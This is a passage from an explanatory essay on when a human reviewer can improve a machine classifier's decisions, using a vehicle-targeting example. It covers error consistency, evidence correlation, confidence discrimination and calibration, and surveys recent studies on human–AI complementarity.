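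These networks are very old, and more accurate models might now make the same errors as people. Newer studies mostly measure this with error consistency, usually written κ. To calculate it, researchers take the share of cases on which two deciders are both right or both wrong, subtract the share expected if their errors were independent, and divide the result by the largest possible difference, which is 1 minus the expected share. In the example with an error correlation of 0.3, the machine and the reviewer are both right or both wrong on 812 of 1,000 vehicles. Independent errors would give 740, so κ is 72/260, or 0.28.

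When two deciders are equally accurate, κ equals the correlation between their errors. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that κ is then the share of responses one decider would have to copy from the other, answering the rest independently, to produce the observed overlap. A reviewer therefore has the right answer for a share a(1 − κ) of the machine's errors, where a is their common accuracy. If both are 80% accurate, the reviewer has the right answer for 80% of the machine's errors when κ is 0 and 48% when κ is 0.4.

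In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found error consistency values between 0 and 0.4 for vision models and people. They distorted images in six unusual ways, such as rebuilding them as mosaics of smaller pictures, so that the models were unlikely to have seen anything similar in training. They tested 58 models and collected 11,400 classifications from 19 people in a laboratory. The best models matched or outperformed the best people, but the range of error consistency was about the same as in earlier research on weaker models, so higher accuracy had not made the models' errors more like people's. However, the participants had only 2.5 seconds to view each image, and a reviewer with more time might make fewer and different errors.

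Low values of κ do not always mean that two deciders work differently. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, show that a gap in accuracy also limits κ. If one decider is 30 percentage points more accurate than the other, κ can't exceed 0.45, however similar their evidence is. A shared preference for one class can raise κ even without any similarity in the evidence.

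Small samples also make κ imprecise. Klein and colleagues calculate that even with 400 images, its 95% confidence interval can be 0.2 wide, about as large as the gap between human–human and human–machine consistency in a well-known study. When they re-analysed that study, which compared 52 models with people, they still found its main result, that people's errors resembled each other's more than they resembled the models'. But most of the differences between individual models were too small to be reliable.

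Qian and colleagues avoid some of these problems by estimating evidence correlations directly, although they used monkeys instead of people. Electrodes recorded activity in visual areas of two macaques' brains while they looked at 3,200 images of objects in eight classes. For every pair of classes, Qian and colleagues found the combination of neural signals that best separated the two, and used its value for each image as the monkey's score. They computed scores for 43 neural networks in the same way. The average correlation was 0.29 between a network and a monkey, and 0.57 between the two monkeys. Steyvers and colleagues had found the same pattern with people.

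Networks that were more accurate on a standard image recognition test also had lower correlations with the monkeys' brains. A group of networks trained on larger datasets averaged only 0.24. If the correlation between a classifier and a human reviewer were also 0.29, the ideal combination would give positive weight to any reviewer with more than 29% of the machine's sensitivity. But these correlations come from a statistical readout of about 100 recorded neurons per animal, and the monkeys were not trying to classify anything.

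*Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined which wrong answers people and machine classifiers gave, as well as which images they got wrong. The people were about 82% accurate on small photographs in ten classes, and the thirteen classifiers were 84.5% to 90% accurate. Although the classifiers had learned from people's labels, mistakes included, they tended to give the same wrong answers as one another and different wrong answers from people. This remained true when the researchers varied the training labels or the type of network.

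In the same study, the images that most machines got wrong were only slightly harder for people than the rest. But the machines were less accurate on images that people disagreed about or took a long time to label. A reviewer can therefore expect to correct more of a machine's errors on images that look easy to people than on images that are ambiguous to everyone.

There is less evidence about general-purpose models that can discuss an image as well as classify it. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) compared such models with people on six tests of reading charts. The models' pattern of errors resembled people's much less than the patterns of two random halves of the human participants resembled each other. This suggests that a human reviewer could correct some of the models' errors, but reading a chart is very different from identifying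 a vehicle, and the models included GPT-4V, which is several generations old.

More recent models often repeat their own errors. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), six models, including GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K3, answered questions about following paths through images, with each model seeing every image three times. Error consistency between runs of the same model ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. When two runs both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence of colours in 42% to 74% of cases. Having such a model check its answer by trying again would therefore leave most of its errors in place, whereas a human reviewer at the levels of consistency found by Li and colleagues would share far fewer of them. However, these results include no comparison with people on the same paths, so the overlap between the errors of human reviewers and those of the newest models remains uncertain.

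### Does any gain disappear above a threshold?

Guo and colleagues claim that a human and a machine together cannot outperform the better of the two when their errors are correlated above a certain threshold. They present this as a theorem that covers every rule for choosing an answer from the two parties' answers and confidence. For two equally accurate deciders, they put the threshold at roughly the deciders' accuracy, so two deciders who are each right 80% of the time could gain by combining their answers only if their error correlation were below about 0.8.

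The standard model contradicts this, since two equally sensitive deciders are more accurate together than alone whenever the correlation between their errors is below 1. The gain comes from averaging their scores, which is a confidence-based rule in the theorem's sense. In Guo and colleagues' model, confidence rises steadily with the score, so anyone who knows both deciders' confidence can work out their scores and average them.

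They describe two radiologists with 75% accuracy and an error correlation of 0.80, and conclude that no such rule could improve on either one. If the radiologists' evidence follows the two bell curves, an error correlation of 0.80 corresponds to an evidence correlation of about 0.96. Averaging the radiologists' scores then gives an accuracy of 75.2%, a gain too small to justify paying for a second radiologist.

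The printed formulas raise further doubts. When two deciders have the same accuracy a, the threshold formula reduces to a²/(1 − a). This gives 0.5 at chance but 3.2 at 80% accuracy, where the threshold stated in the text is 0.8. A correlation can't exceed 1, so a threshold of 3.2 would rule out nothing. Guo and colleagues do note that the formula is exact only near chance and that the threshold for more accurate deciders also depends on their sensitivities.

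But their formula for the best possible team accuracy also fails when both deciders perform at chance. It adds a share of the better decider's errors to that decider's accuracy. For two independent guessers this share is one half, so the formula gives two people tossing coins an accuracy of 75%. For two independent deciders with 80% accuracy, it gives 97.7%. Even always choosing the correct answer when either decider gave it would reach only 96%, and the ideal combination of their evidence reaches 88.3%.

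An overriding reviewer who is less sensitive than the machine faces a different kind of limit, which applies to the correlation between their evidence and the machine's. The limit equals the reviewer's sensitivity divided by the machine's. Two deciders can both be very accurate and have highly correlated evidence without reaching this limit, as long as neither is much better than the other.

The same paper's data are more convincing than its theorem. Guo and colleagues analysed 4,000 human–machine pairs from Steyvers and colleagues' experiment with distorted photographs. In the 2,153 pairs below the threshold, combining the answers raised accuracy by an average of 4.2 percentage points over the better member alone. In the 1,847 pairs at or above it, the average gain was 0.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.2 to 0.8.

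Pairs with more overlap gained less, as the standard model predicts. The average gain was close to zero, but the interval includes gains of the size the model allows for highly correlated pairs, so the result does not rule out a gain. A statistical rule combined the answers, weighting each party by its confidence. The combined answers reflect how much information the pairs had between them, so they give a rough upper limit on what reviewers could achieve by making their own overrides.

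### Guaranteed gains when the quality of the evidence is uncertain

The combination formula requires the two sensitivities and the correlation. A commander with a new reviewer may not know any of these precisely, and a weight that would help with a good reviewer could hurt with a poor one. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study when a gain is guaranteed despite this uncertainty.

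In the model, a person has a noisy signal about an unknown quantity and gets a second signal from a machine. The person knows how the two signals vary together but not how closely the machine's signal follows the truth. The person wants a rule that does at least as well as using their own signal alone for every quality of machine signal in a given set, and better for at least one.

Such a rule exists if the machine's signal has at least a minimum positive relation to the truth and the errors in the two signals are not positively correlated. An error here is the amount by which a signal misses the truth, so the correlation between errors corresponds to ρ, not to the overlap of right and wrong answers. As in the derivation above, the person subtracts from the machine's signal the part that their own signal predicts, then adds a small multiple of the remainder to their own estimate. When the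 errors are not positively correlated, the remainder must point towards the truth, so adding a small enough multiple of it is safe.

When errors are positively correlated, the remainder might be negatively related to the truth. A gain is then guaranteed only if the machine's minimum informativeness is high enough, and the person's signal noisy enough, to outweigh the largest plausible amount of shared error. A person who knows the full relation between the signals and the truth, however, can benefit whenever the remainder has any relation to the truth, even a negative one. The exception, a remainder unrelated to the truth, is the same as in the combination formula, where the less sensitive signal is worthless only at one exact value of ρ.

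Byun and Wilder also consider yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to fund a project. For these, the safe rule is to overrule the person only if even a pessimistic reading of the machine's signal supports doing so. A similar policy for human overrides would be to override the classifier only when doing so is justified under every plausible estimate of the reviewer's skill.

The argument uses the human alone as the baseline, but it also works with the roles swapped, so that the machine is the baseline and the reviewer supplies the uncertain signal. In the vehicle model, a small positive weight on the reviewer's score is sure to raise accuracy if the lowest plausible value of d_H is greater than the highest plausible value of ρ times d_M. With a machine sensitivity of 2 and a correlation of at most 0.4, the reviewer needs a sensitivity above 0.8, or more than about 66% accuracy alone. If the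 correlation could be as high as 0.75, the reviewer must be more than 77% accurate. If the correlation is certain to be zero or negative, a small weight on the score of any reviewer who is better than chance raises accuracy.

Byun and Wilder compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini on two collections of questions, and found that human and machine errors were positively correlated on both. The correlation was 0.96 on ForecastBench, which covers future events and economic data, and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. Some overlap is inevitable in forecasting, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. The 0.96 correlation is therefore weak evidence about errors on images, where the answer already exists and a closer look may reveal it.

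The researchers also tried to reduce the overlap by changing their instructions to the models. Asking for contrarian reasoning lowered the correlation on ForecastBench from 0.96 to 0.50, while asking the model to predict and correct human errors raised it to almost 1. The correlation became negative only once, at −0.34, when they used the contrarian instruction for the social science experiments. The model's own forecasts became less accurate there, but the safe combination improved. Its mean squared error was 0.00490, compared with 0.00524 for the statistically calibrated human forecasts and 0.00510 for the combination with the model's ordinary forecasts.

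## What the reviewer's confidence must show

A reviewer whose mistakes differ from the machine's still has to work out when to override it. A yes/no opinion about the vehicle isn't enough for this without some indication of how strong the opinion is. If a reviewer with only a yes/no opinion is less accurate than the machine, overriding it whenever the two disagree lowers accuracy, however much or little their errors overlap.

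To prove this, let b be the share of cases that both get right, m the share that only the machine gets right, and k the share that only the reviewer gets right. The machine's accuracy is b + m and the reviewer's is b + k, so

m − k = machine's accuracy − reviewer's accuracy.

Among the disagreements, the cases where only the machine is right (m) outnumber those where only the reviewer is right (k) by the difference in accuracy. Overriding the machine at every disagreement corrects k labels and makes m labels wrong, so the pair is only as accurate as the reviewer. Overriding it at a random half of the disagreements loses half as much accuracy. The reviewer could also reverse labels they agree with, but that would help only if the two were wrong together more often than right together, which is impossible when their accuracies add up to more than 100%.

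The error correlation does not affect this gap. If the machine is 90% accurate and the reviewer is 80% accurate, the gap is 100 vehicles in 1,000 in every row of the earlier table of error correlations. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) similarly notes that a weighted majority vote between only two predictors can never be more accurate than the better one.

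### A reviewer who is better at one kind of disagreement

The proof treats all disagreements alike, but a reviewer may be more reliable when they want to change "military" to "civilian" than when they want to do the opposite. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 vehicles are military. The machine recognises 480 of the military vehicles and 420 of the civilian ones, so it is 90% accurate. The reviewer recognises 475 and 325, which makes them 80% accurate. If their errors are independent within each class, they disagree on these vehicles:

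| | Really military | Really civilian |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's label "military", reviewer's opinion "civilian" | 24 | 52 |
| Machine's label "civilian", reviewer's opinion "military" | 19 | 147 |

Overall, the machine is right in 171 disagreements and the reviewer in 71, so the gap is still 100. But when the machine labels a vehicle "military" and the reviewer thinks it is civilian, the reviewer is right 52 times and the machine 24. A reviewer who overrides only those labels raises accuracy to 92.8%.

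This works because the reviewer answers "military" whenever they are in doubt, and "civilian" only when the evidence for it is strong. The yes/no opinion therefore contains some information about confidence, but only when the answer is "civilian".

With more classes, a method can use more kinds of disagreement between the human and the machine, but it also has more to learn. Kerrigan and colleagues tested a method that used only the human's and the machine's labels, weighted by how often each gave each label to images of each true class. The method did not combine the labels effectively on small photographs in ten classes. It succeeded with one network on distorted photographs in 16 classes, but only after training on a large number of images with known answers.

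### Overriding only when sure

The reviewer's confidence can help identify the disagreements in which the reviewer should override the machine. Suppose again that the machine is 90% accurate, the reviewer is 80% accurate and their errors are independent. The reviewer feels sure about 400 of the 1,000 vehicles and overrides the machine only on those. The final accuracy then depends on how often the reviewer is right about those 400.

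| | Sure answers 98% right | Sure answers 88% right |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the reviewer's unsure answers | 68.0% | 74.7% |
| Reviewer's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Corrections per 1,000 vehicles | 39.2 | 35.2 |
| Spoiled decisions per 1,000 vehicles | 7.2 | 43.2 |
| Accuracy of the pair | 93.2% | 89.2% |

The final label comes from the reviewer for the 400 vehicles the reviewer is sure about, and from the machine for the other 600. If 98% of the reviewer's sure answers are right, accuracy is 0.4 × 0.98 + 0.6 × 0.90, or 93.2%. If 88% are right, accuracy is 89.2%, which is worse than the machine alone, even though the reviewer's overall accuracy is the same in both cases. The ratio of h to f falls from 49 to 7.3, below the 9 that the break-even rule requires.

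Letting the reviewer override the machine changes accuracy by s(c − a), where s is the share of cases on which the reviewer is sure, c is the reviewer's accuracy on those cases, and a is the machine's accuracy. Overriding therefore raises accuracy only if the reviewer's sure answers are more accurate than the machine. The accuracy of the unsure answers doesn't matter, because the reviewer never acts on them.

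The formula needs a correction when the machine also does better on the vehicles that the reviewer finds easy. Suppose the machine is right on 99% of the vehicles the reviewer is sure about and 84% of the others, so it is still 90% accurate overall. In that case, the reviewer whose sure answers are 98% correct lowers accuracy to 89.6%. To raise accuracy, the reviewer must be right more often than the machine on the same vehicles, and the reviewer may not know how accurate the machine is on them.

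### Calibration is not enough

A reviewer's confidence must distinguish between vehicles as well as be calibrated. A reviewer who is right on 80% of vehicles and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but is no more useful than one who gives only a yes/no opinion, because the confidence is the same for every vehicle.

The reviewer needs confidence discrimination, meaning higher confidence when right than when wrong. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) lists several measures of it. The easiest to interpret is the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half. The reviewer who always answers "80%" has an AUC of 0.5, the same as guessing. In the table above, the reviewer whose sure answers are 98% right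 has an AUC of 0.725, and the one whose sure answers are 88% right has an AUC of 0.60.

Poor calibration is often easier to fix. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) notes that it can often be improved afterwards with techniques such as Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts stated confidence into observed accuracy. Suppose a timid reviewer is right on 98% of the vehicles where they state 60% confidence, and on 68% of those where they state 55%. A commander with the reviewer's record can read "60%" as 98%. Conversion can't help with the reviewer who always answers "80%", because every answer would convert to the same number.

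Li and Steyvers (2025), in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, calculated how much confidence discrimination is worth. In their model, one party's confidence, after a logarithmic transformation, follows a bell curve with a higher mean when the party is right than when it is wrong. The distance between the two means in standard deviations, written δ here, measures confidence discrimination, and the AUC equals Φ(δ/√2). For each case, a statistical rule takes the answer of the party more likely to be right.

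Applied to a reviewer with accuracy a_H and a machine that shows no confidence and has accuracy a, their formula is

accuracy of the pair = a[a_HΦ(r) + (1 − a_H)Φ(r + δ)] + a_H[1 − Φ(r)].

Here r sets the level of confidence above which the reviewer should override. It equals the difference between the logarithms of the machine's and the reviewer's odds of being right, divided by δ, minus δ/2. Below that level the machine's label stands, and it is right with probability a. The final term counts the reviewer's right answers above it. The formula assumes that the machine's errors are independent of the reviewer's, and gives these results with a 90% accurate machine:

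| Reviewer's accuracy alone | Reviewer's AUC | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.64 | 90.1% |
| 80% | 0.76 | 91.3% |
| 80% | 0.92 | 94.4% |
| 85% | 0.76 | 92.1% |
| 75% | 0.92 | 93.7% |

The reviewer with 75% accuracy and an AUC of 0.92 is more useful than the one with 85% accuracy and an AUC of 0.76, which Li and Steyvers call an inversion. A commander who chose between these two by accuracy alone would pick the less useful one.

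Li and Steyvers tested the model on 4,000 human–machine pairs from the experiment with distorted photographs. Predicted and actual accuracy correlated at 0.92. This correlation supports the model less than it seems to, because almost any model would predict that pairs with accurate members do well. Guo and colleagues, for example, report correlations of 0.94 and 0.91 for their own model, even though its formulas fail in simple cases.

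A regression that held both parties' accuracy constant is more informative. Combined accuracy was higher when either the human's or the machine's confidence better separated correct answers from errors, though the machine's effect was about half what the model predicted. Li and Steyvers also found apparent inversions among the human participants. However, they used the same images to estimate how accurate each level of confidence was and to score the pairs, which probably makes the results look better than they are. Participants also never had to decide when to override.

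### Why no fixed rule is safe

Even when both parties are calibrated and their confidence varies usefully from case to case, two natural-seeming ways of combining their judgments can be less accurate than either party alone. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove this for following whoever is more confident and for averaging the two probabilities.

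Their theorem covers two-class tasks in which each party gives a calibrated probability and a fixed rule turns the probabilities into a label. They call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the least accurate party, whatever the cases are like. This standard is very low, since a reliable rule can still be less accurate than the most accurate party. Yet only rules that essentially always follow the same party meet it.

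The construction in their proof gives a small example with 41 vehicles, 4 civilian and 37 military. The reviewer can't tell the 4 civilian vehicles from one of the military ones, so they give each of those five a 20% probability of being military. They recognise the other 36 with certainty. The machine recognises the military vehicle that confuses the reviewer, but it can't tell the 4 civilian vehicles from the other 36 military ones, so it gives each of those 40 a 90% probability of being military. Both the reviewer and the machine are perfectly calibrated.

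| Vehicles | True class | Reviewer's probability of "military" | Machine's probability of "military" | More confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Civilian | 20% | 90% | "Military" (wrong) |
| 1 | Military | 20% | 100% | "Military" (right) |
| 36 | Military | 100% | 90% | "Military" (right) |

On the 4 civilian vehicles, the machine is more confident than the reviewer and wrong every time. Following whichever is more confident therefore gets 37 of the 41 vehicles right, the same as the machine alone, while the reviewer alone gets 40. If we add a second group of 41 vehicles in which the reviewer and the machine swap roles, each alone gets 77 of the 82 right, but following the more confident one gets only 74. Averaging their probabilities produces the same labels.

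Changing the rule to follow the reviewer whenever the probabilities are 20% and 90% would work for the first group but fail on others. The same construction gives a set of 46 vehicles on which the changed rule gets 37 right, no more than the reviewer alone, while the machine gets 45. Peng and colleagues' proof combines such sets so that the rule is less accurate than both the reviewer and the machine.

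The reason is that calibration is an average over all the cases that receive the same probability. The machine's 90% is correct for its 40 vehicles taken together, but the reviewer's opinion splits them into 36 that are all military and 4 that are all civilian. Once the reviewer has given one of these vehicles 20%, the machine's 90% no longer means that nine in ten such vehicles are military, because none of them are. The same problem affected the reviewer whose sure answers were 98% right, while the machine was right on 99% of the same vehicles.

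If a calibrated reviewer overrides the machine only when certain, the override can never turn a correct decision into a wrong one. If every vehicle the reviewer calls certainly civilian is civilian, then so are the ones among them that the machine labels "military". A probability of 95% or even 99.9% offers no such guarantee, because the few exceptions might all be cases where the machine disagrees. Peng and colleagues suggest having one party decide and the other correct only obvious errors, as when automated systems make line calls in tennis. This suits a reviewer who sometimes sees something decisive, such as a row of bus passengers, but the guarantee holds only if the reviewer is right every time they claim to be certain.

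### What restores a gain

The theorem rules out a guarantee for a rule chosen without knowing how the two parties' predictions relate. It doesn't show that human–machine pairs usually do badly. Peng and colleagues find that combination can work when the person choosing the rule knows that the predictions are independent, or knows how the parties behave jointly.

If the two parties' evidence is independent within each class and the classes are equally common, their odds multiply. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 90% is odds of 9 to 1. The product is 9 to 4, or a 69% probability that the vehicle is military, so following the machine would be correct. The earlier gain from overriding only when sure also depended on independence.

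Data on how the two parties behave together can replace that assumption. In the example of 82 vehicles, a record of past cases would show that whenever one party gives 20% and the other 90%, the vehicle is civilian. A rule based on that record would classify all 82 correctly. Choosing which cases to refer to a reviewer relies on the same kind of data.

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) studies a related problem, where a statistical rule combines a human's label with a machine's probabilities. Even an ideal combination can be miscalibrated with respect to what the human knows. The paper considers multicalibration, which requires the machine's probabilities to be correct within many overlapping groups of cases as well as overall. But if those groups captured everything the human knows, the machine's probabilities would already reflect that knowledge, and the human's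 label would add nothing.

The theorem also depends on measuring success by the share of correct labels. Peng and colleagues point out that if errors are measured by the squared distance between the probability and the truth, averaging the two parties' probabilities always does at least as well as the worse party. They also leave open whether the theorem extends to more than two classes.

Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proves a second impossibility result. In two-class tasks, no rule whose output lies between the human's and the machine's probabilities can achieve complementarity under any of the usual measures of error. This result is narrower than it sounds, because Ferrario compares the pair with the better of the two predictions on each case, not with each party's average accuracy. For labels, that standard is the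 perfect chooser from the first section, who would reach 98% with the 90% accurate machine and the 80% accurate reviewer if their errors were independent. The pair that reaches 93.2% falls short of that but is more accurate than either party alone. Ferrario says that both comparisons are legitimate and answer different questions. A commander deciding whether to add a reviewer needs the comparison of averages.

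### Using the machine's confidence

A reviewer with only a yes/no opinion can still help if the machine's confidence is informative. Suppose the machine is 95% accurate on 800 vehicles and 70% accurate on the other 200, and its confidence distinguishes the two groups. A reviewer who is 80% accurate on both groups should decide the 200 doubtful vehicles. They would get 160 of those right, compared with the machine's 140, so overall accuracy would rise from 90% to 92%.

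Kerrigan and colleagues built a combination of this kind. Their rule multiplies the machine's probability for each class by how often the reviewer gives the observed label to members of that class, then picks the class with the largest product. With two classes and a reviewer who is 80% accurate on both, the rule follows the reviewer unless the machine is more than 80% confident in the other class.

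On small photographs in ten classes, the error rate was 6.1% for one network, 4.6% for the human labels, and 2.9% for the two combined. On distorted photographs, the rates were 11.1%, 10.0% and 6.6%. Ten images with known answers were enough to fit the combination effectively.

Kerrigan and colleagues also varied a network's confidence without changing its labels. When the network was far too confident, the combination's error rate approached the network's, because the human's label could rarely change the result. When the network was not nearly confident enough, the error rate approached the human's. Calibrating the network gave a lower error rate than either extreme. Calibration can't create information, but it matters when a rule compares one party's confidence with the other's.

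People have more trouble than a statistical rule does when using a machine's confidence. Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, argue that a rational decision-maker will give a prediction more weight when the machine is more confident. Data from people who stated their confidence before and after seeing a classifier's advice support this. People raised their confidence in an outcome by more when the classifier was more confident in it, whatever their own confidence had been beforehand.

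This is sensible only if the machine's confidence is aligned with the human's. Roughly, alignment means that an outcome never becomes less likely when either party becomes more confident of it. Calibration doesn't ensure this. Suppose the machine gives 200 vehicles a 60% probability of being military, and 120 of them are. It gives another 200 a probability of 80%, and 160 of them are. The reviewer has no idea about 150 of the 400 vehicles:

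| Machine's probability of "military" | Vehicles the reviewer is unsure about | Of which military |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 55 |
| 80% | 50 | 20 |

The reviewer's 50% confidence is also calibrated, since 75 of the 150 vehicles are military. But among these vehicles, "military" is less likely to be right when the machine gives it a higher probability. Perhaps the machine is very confident about tracked excavators, and the reviewer can't make them out. The best policy is to answer "military" when the machine gives 60% and "civilian" when it gives 80%, which gets 85 right. A reviewer who gives more weight to higher confidence would never do this, so can get at most 75 right.

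Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that when the machine's confidence is misaligned with the reviewer's, any policy that always gives more weight to higher machine confidence can fall short of the best one. When the two are aligned, some policy of this kind is close to the best. They found misalignment in three tasks, involving art, sarcasm and census data, and report results there that fit the theorem. Designers should therefore use data on the reviewer's confidence to adjust the machine's, instead of calibrating the machine by itself.

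### Weaker humans and stronger language models

An experiment with language models shows how much confidence can matter when the human is less accurate than the machine. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024) used BrainBench, a test of telling the real abstract of a neuroscience paper from a version with altered results. The study compared 503 answers from 171 neuroscience experts with those of three versions of Llama 2, a family of language models from 2023. All three models were more accurate than the experts.

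The models' confidence was based on how much more predictable one version was to them than the other. The experts rated their own confidence on a slider. The experts' answers were 63.2% right at low confidence, 66.5% at moderate confidence and 81.9% at high confidence, so their ratings were mainly useful for separating high-confidence answers from the rest. Even the high-confidence answers were far from the certainty that would make an override safe under Peng and colleagues' theorem.

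Yáñez and colleagues used logistic regression to combine the team members' answers. Each member's confidence was positive if they chose one version of the abstract and negative if they chose the other, and the regression fitted a weight for each member. To test the weights fairly, the researchers fitted the weights for each abstract without using any answers about that abstract.

Adding a human improved every team of one, two or three models. But when Yáñez and colleagues treated every answer as equally confident, teams with a human no longer reliably did better than teams of models alone. The yes/no proof predicts this for a human paired with a single model, because each question has two possible answers and the human is less accurate.

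Confidence mattered less on the distorted photographs. Adding a human also improved every team there, but removing confidence made no significant difference to teams of humans and machines. One possible reason is that the exception to the yes/no proof can apply when there are 16 classes, since a person may be reliably better at particular distinctions. Another is that ratings of low, medium and high were too coarse to add much.

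No expert in the study saw a model's answer, so the gains show how much the experts' confidence helped a statistical rule, not whether the experts would have chosen the right answers to override. Yáñez and colleagues also avoided the models that scored highest on BrainBench, because a much better model could leave the human with nothing to add. The models they used are now several generations old.

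Byun and Wilder got less encouraging results from their forecasting experiments with GPT-5, and they conclude that developers may need to intervene during training to produce the pattern of errors that would guarantee a gain. The two findings are compatible because Yáñez and colleagues learned their weights from cases with known answers, while Byun and Wilder's guarantee has to hold without such cases.

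## Information the reviewer has and the machine lacks

In the last two sections, the reviewer mostly judged the same image as the machine and could help only by reading it differently. A reviewer with private information, such as the radio message about a relief convoy, can be useful even if they are much worse than the machine at recognising vehicles. The usefulness of that information depends on how much of it the machine's output already reflects and whether it is strong enough to change a label.

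### The marginal value of the reviewer's evidence

The marginal value of the reviewer's information is the best accuracy attainable with both the machine's output and the reviewer's evidence, minus the best accuracy attainable with the machine's output alone. "Best attainable" refers to an ideal decider who knows how often each combination of output and evidence goes with each class, and always picks the likelier class. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, define the same quantity for any decision with a payoff. If R is the ideal decider's average payoff,

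value of the evidence = R(machine's output and evidence) − R(machine's output).

If a right label scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, R is accuracy. The value of the evidence can't be negative because an ideal decider can ignore it, but a real reviewer can still do harm by misusing it.

The reviewer's evidence has no value if, among vehicles with the same machine output, it is equally common in both classes. This is the case when the reviewer's only evidence is the machine's score, read off a second screen.

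It is also zero if the evidence is informative but never strong enough to change a label. Suppose the machine gives 1,000 vehicles a 95% probability of being military, and 950 of them are. The odds that any one of them is military are 19 to 1. The reviewer notices a cue, such as household goods piled on the roof, that is 10 times as common among the civilian vehicles in this group as among the military ones. The odds fall to 19 to 10, or 66%, so the reviewer should keep the label. If the cue were 30 times as common among the civilian vehicles, the odds would be 19 to 30, or 39%, and the reviewer should override the label.

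| | Cue 10 times as common | Cue 30 times as common |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian vehicles with the cue | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Military vehicles with the cue | 57 of 950 | 19 of 950 |
| Probability of "military" given the cue | 66% | 39% |
| Change in right labels if the reviewer overrides on the cue | −27 | +11 |
| Marginal value of the cue | 0 | 1.1 percentage points |

An override is right when the cue's ratio exceeds p/(1 − p), where p is the machine's probability for its label. This is the break-even rule applied to a single vehicle. (If a wrongful attack were twice as bad as a lost valid one, the weaker cue would be enough for a veto.)

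The ratio has to come from vehicles with the same machine output. Household goods might be 30 times as common on civilian vehicles as on military ones overall, but only 3 times as common among vehicles with the same output. This is because the machine's input also includes the roof, so the machine has already given most vehicles carrying household goods a low probability of being military.

A cue's value also depends on what else the reviewer knows. If two cues are each 10 times as common among the civilian vehicles as among the military ones, and independent within each class, a vehicle with both has a 16% probability of being military. About 18 civilian and 3 military vehicles would have both, so overriding the classifier when both are present raises accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, even though overriding it on either cue alone would not improve accuracy.

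### A common pool of cues

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models how much of one party's information the other already has. The human and the machine draw on a common pool of cues, each of which measures the same unknown quantity with equal precision and independent noise. The human's judgment and the machine's output are each the average of the cues that party has. When both use the same cue, its noise enters both averages, which produces the evidence correlation discussed earlier.

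Amin and colleagues study what the machine adds to the human. Their overlap coefficient, λ, is the share of the machine's cues that the human also uses. They prove that an ideal human gains more from the machine when it is more accurate, and less when λ is higher or the human already knows more.

A commander who already has the machine needs to know the reverse, namely what the human adds. The relevant share is then the number of common cues divided by the number the reviewer uses, written μ here. Swapping the roles in Amin and colleagues' formula shows that a reviewer with n cues adds as much as

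n(1 − μ)²/(1 − λμ)

entirely new cues would. The two shares can be very different. Suppose the machine uses 60 cues and the reviewer uses 20, of which 15 are also among the machine's. Then λ is only 25%, so the machine has a lot to teach the reviewer. But μ is 75%, so the reviewer has little to teach the machine.

The table applies this to vehicles, with the two classes equally common. In every row, the machine alone is 84.1% accurate and the reviewer alone is 71.8% accurate.

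| The reviewer's 20 cues | Equivalent number of new cues | Accuracy of the ideal combination |
|---|---|---|
| None shared with the machine | 20 | 87.6% |
| 15 shared, reviewer states the 5 new ones separately | 5 | 85.1% |
| 15 shared, reviewer gives one overall judgment | 1.5 | 84.4% |
| All 20 shared | 0 | 84.1% |

The second and third rows differ because an overall judgment mixes the five new cues with fifteen that the machine has already counted, and nobody who sees only that judgment can fully separate them. "There is a convoy notice for this road" is therefore more useful than "I'm 70% sure it's civilian", even if the notice is the main reason for the 70%. A reviewer who makes the final decision can separate the new cues privately by asking what they know that the machine could not have used.

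In this model, the evidence correlation equals μ times the ratio of the reviewer's sensitivity to the machine's. By the earlier condition, the reviewer is worthless when the correlation equals that ratio, which happens here only when the machine already has all of the reviewer's cues.

Amin and colleagues divide cues into those the machine could access, such as records and test results, and those it can't, such as some observations made on the spot. They argue that λ stays roughly constant as the machine takes in more accessible cues, because it picks up cues familiar and unfamiliar to the reviewer in the same proportion. But the share of the reviewer's cues that the machine has, which is the share that matters for a reviewer, grows. With λ at 25%, a machine that grows from 40 cues to 60 goes from having 10 of the reviewer's 20 cues to having 15. Only the cues the machine can't access are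 safe from this, and a new sensor or data feed can make those accessible too.

The model is theoretical, and Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real tasks to future work. The figures above also assume ideal use of the evidence. A reviewer who counts the shared cues twice will improve accuracy less, and may lower it.

### Rare targets and the value of agreement

Two pieces of evidence that are each too weak to act on can be enough together. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people. A doctor and a machine each detect 70% of cases and each raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. A single flag from either means only a 6.5% chance of disease, because healthy people far outnumber sick ones. If the doctor and the machine judge independently and both flag the same person, the chance is 83.1%.

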